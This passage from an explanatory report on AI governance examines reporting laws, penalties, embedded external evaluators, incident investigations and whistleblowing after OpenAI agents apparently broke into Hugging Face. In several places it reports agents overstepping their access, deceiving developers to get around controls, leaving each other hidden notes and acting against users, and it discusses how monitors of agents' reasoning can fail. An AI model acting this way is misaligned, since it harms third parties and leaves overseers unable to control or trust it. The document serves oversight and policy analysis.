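None of these laws requires a safety team of a particular size. Under the Code of Practice, companies should give appropriate resources to the people who manage risk, but Lark's developer could claim that eight people were as appropriate as twenty.

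None of them requires a company to fix a particular red-team finding either. Article 55 comes close, because a developer that doesn't address a serious enough danger has failed to reduce a systemic risk. The European Commission can then demand a fix, or restrict or recall the model, but only if it knows about the finding. Officials might see the finding in the report that companies following the Code send the AI Office before releasing each model.

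The reporting deadlines do little about unwatched drift, because they start only when the company learns of an incident. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 20, a week after the agents had lost their access, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until that day. A developer that cuts its monitoring may therefore also delay its duty to report.

The attack might not have counted as a reportable incident anyway. The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, but most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. The company might still have owed a report on the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 leaves less of a gap, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But its definition of a critical safety incident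 mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met that test. The alert of June 27 was a near miss and would almost certainly not have qualified.

The American penalties are small. One violation of SB 53 costs a company at most about $1 million, half the penalty that would have made the $5 million precaution in the earlier example worth buying, although several violations could add up. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's level in August 2026, takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.2 billion.

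State prosecutors can learn more than any of these reports would include, because they can subpoena emails and meeting notes. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Those records might show what the on-call staff wrote when they let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes companies publish what their engineers asked of an agent and what the agent did. That would help explain an agent's behaviour, but not why staff had ignored a warning about it.

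### Promises a company can rewrite

SB 53 also gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework, and California can fine it for not following that framework. If Lark's developer had pledged in its framework never to launch with a critical finding open, the state could have fined it over the intrusion phrasing. But a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can weaken it in advance by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

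In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a major promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

This argument is serious, and the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives it some support. But the promise now lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, a revision looks like drift if it follows competitors' moves and becomes more permissive. Other parts of the revision look more like learning, such as Anthropic's commitment to regular public Risk Reports. Anthropic also halted its riskier training environments that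 summer without the pledge, which is better evidence of its priorities than either version of the policy.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments each made to the White House in 2023 or 2024, using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since a company could have good security and not describe it publicly. High scores are also limited evidence of a sound process. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a year of the study, and the scoring didn't cover whether staff stop a run after an alert.

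The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September 2026. Executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Its most useful promise is that companies will work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Two signatories have since begun to do this in more detail than the accord required.

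### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with some of an employee's access. She can look into all four kinds of failure. She can count the people still working on safety, ask what became of a red-team finding, compare this month's logs with last month's, and find out who received a warning. How much of this she can do depends on the terms of her access.

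OpenAI placed tight limits on the evaluators in its first trial of an outside review. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they had been able to do so in some earlier work.

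OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The finding therefore had a reported fix but no independent retest, which is the point where Lark's red team lost the intrusion phrasing. An agreement could solve this cheaply by bringing the evaluators back for a week to test the fixes.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data,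 legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but see less than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

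On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
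- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish.

Depending on the task, the evaluators embedded at OpenAI may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September 12 pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. That criticism seems right for now, since each group has a defined project and none has a general right to look beyond it. An evaluator could do its project well and never learn that another team has lost half its staff. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and expects longer engagements later.

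### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators should have full editorial control. The companies they examine should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The signatories also want several evaluator organisations at each company, and the public to know the terms of access and where evaluators disagree.

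Accenture, a consulting firm and one of Anthropic's evaluators, appears to have a conflict of interest. In December 2025, it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services to businesses. Accenture may have useful expertise in controls and audits, and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But a firm that profits when Claude sells has a reason to avoid a damaging report, even if it owns no shares.

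METR takes no payment for this kind of work, but it depends on companies for access, and its investigators knew this when they drafted their Hugging Face report. Barkett and colleagues would remove both pressures by using evaluators who have independent funding and whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation. That access would require a law. A small levy on developers could easily cover the funding, since thirty evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $15 million, or less than 0.04 percent of $40 billion in revenue.

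UA.News notes that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Even with these powers, supervisors who had found much of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank didn't force it to fix the problems quickly enough. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An embedded evaluator at an AI company can publish its findings but can't force the company to fix anything.

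### Investigating the company as well as the model

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of every such serious incident (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

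Investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. This would require running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would include retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could all take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first report to give the public the basic facts.

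The later inquiry by METR and Redwood Research covered only part of this list, because its agreed scope left out the events in training. The list itself is mostly about why the model misbehaved. It omits the main questions for a process failure, which are why OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 and who had decided that the June alert didn't justify a stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board examines a company's process as well as its technology. Its report on the Uber crash, for example, covers the company's lack of a safety division and the car's software. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence, but it can't fine them or order changes. American law also largely keeps its conclusions about cause out of damages suits, so witnesses have less reason to hold back. The board publishes its findings in full, which is part of why Barkett and colleagues recommend it as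 a model for AI.

Such investigations are weakened by their slowness. The Uber report took twenty months, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three. By the time a similar report appeared, the company might have replaced the model, the monitor and many of its managers. The findings about decisions would stay useful longer than those about the model, since a company can repeat the mistake of July 7 with any system.

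An investigation board also starts with an accident, whereas most of the warnings in these cases came from near misses. In aviation, pilots and controllers can report those confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault version for AI. An engineer who had seen agents leaving each other notes in May but wasn't sure it mattered could report it there. With only a few large developers, however, a report about an unusual event might identify both the company and the person who wrote it.

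### What an employee may say

Much of what the public knows about failures inside AI companies came from employees. They revealed what share of computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received, and that sycophancy had been discussed internally before the GPT-4o update. Staff can report a cut team or an ignored warning long before an audit.

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned. The practice became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to a reporter at Vox. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

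The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk, let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and tolerate open criticism. Their most contested request was that companies not punish anyone who publicly discloses confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Companies can reasonably object that an employee who misjudges a risk could reveal valuable secrets or help an attacker.

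SB 53 meets some of these requests. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell whoever uses it each month what they are doing about the report, so these warnings get some of the follow-up that red-team findings lack.

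SB 53's whistleblower protections have considerable gaps. An engineer on an ordinary product team who discovers a danger may not qualify. The people whom the law lets an employee tell do not include reporters or outside evaluators. A chatbot that flatters users into stopping their medication would probably not pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

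### The three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected three employees of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called them into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way, since many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also erase the record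 that could have cleared the employees.

Each of the three researchers gives a different reason for being fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies doing so (both statements appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Wang says the issue was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design.

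OpenAI's research leaders answered on October 9 in a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that the company doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI gave no specifics, saying that employment matters are private. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR. AFP had earlier reported, in a story carried by The Standard, that the alleged violations included work with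 an outside organisation that evaluates models.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public record. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without naming other people or revealing the secret it wanted to protect. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, but they gave details, such as Wang's requests to IT, that OpenAI could contradict if they were false. Korbak infers that the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

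On a plain reading, SB 53 would not protect a conversation with METR, but it might protect Korbak's internal warnings. If he showed that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

The dismissals can damage oversight even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because its other employees don't know what they are allowed to share. Wang wrote on X that she was worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An embedded evaluator depends on casual conversations with people who know where to look. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry, and they ask the company to state clearly what staff may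 share. Anthropic has done some of this by telling employees to treat METR's team much like colleagues, except on listed subjects.

Model architecture is on Anthropic's list, and it was also what OpenAI was keeping secret. Both companies have a good commercial reason for secrecy. But the researchers warned that some new architectures could make a model's reasoning harder to read, which would weaken the monitors that evaluators are there to check. An evaluator who can't discuss architecture may learn that a monitor has become less reliable without learning why.

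The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was among the four groups that signed in November.

### A resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI voluntarily that October, and nobody has accused him of sharing secrets. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. Within about a week of his resignation, The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Under the 2023 exit terms, he could have lost his vested equity for publishing it.

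Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and to develop a science for determining whether models behave well when unobserved before building much more capable ones. Tom's Hardware quotes him comparing AI with nuclear power, where he said engineers use far more redundancy even though a meltdown would do less harm than an irreversible loss of control over AI.

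OpenAI replied that it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced a few weeks earlier, supports the last claim.

Robinson was well placed to see the culture he describes, but his essay is weaker evidence than a dated memo would be about whether managers ignored a particular warning. His argument about trial and error is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not undo what its agents did at Hugging Face.
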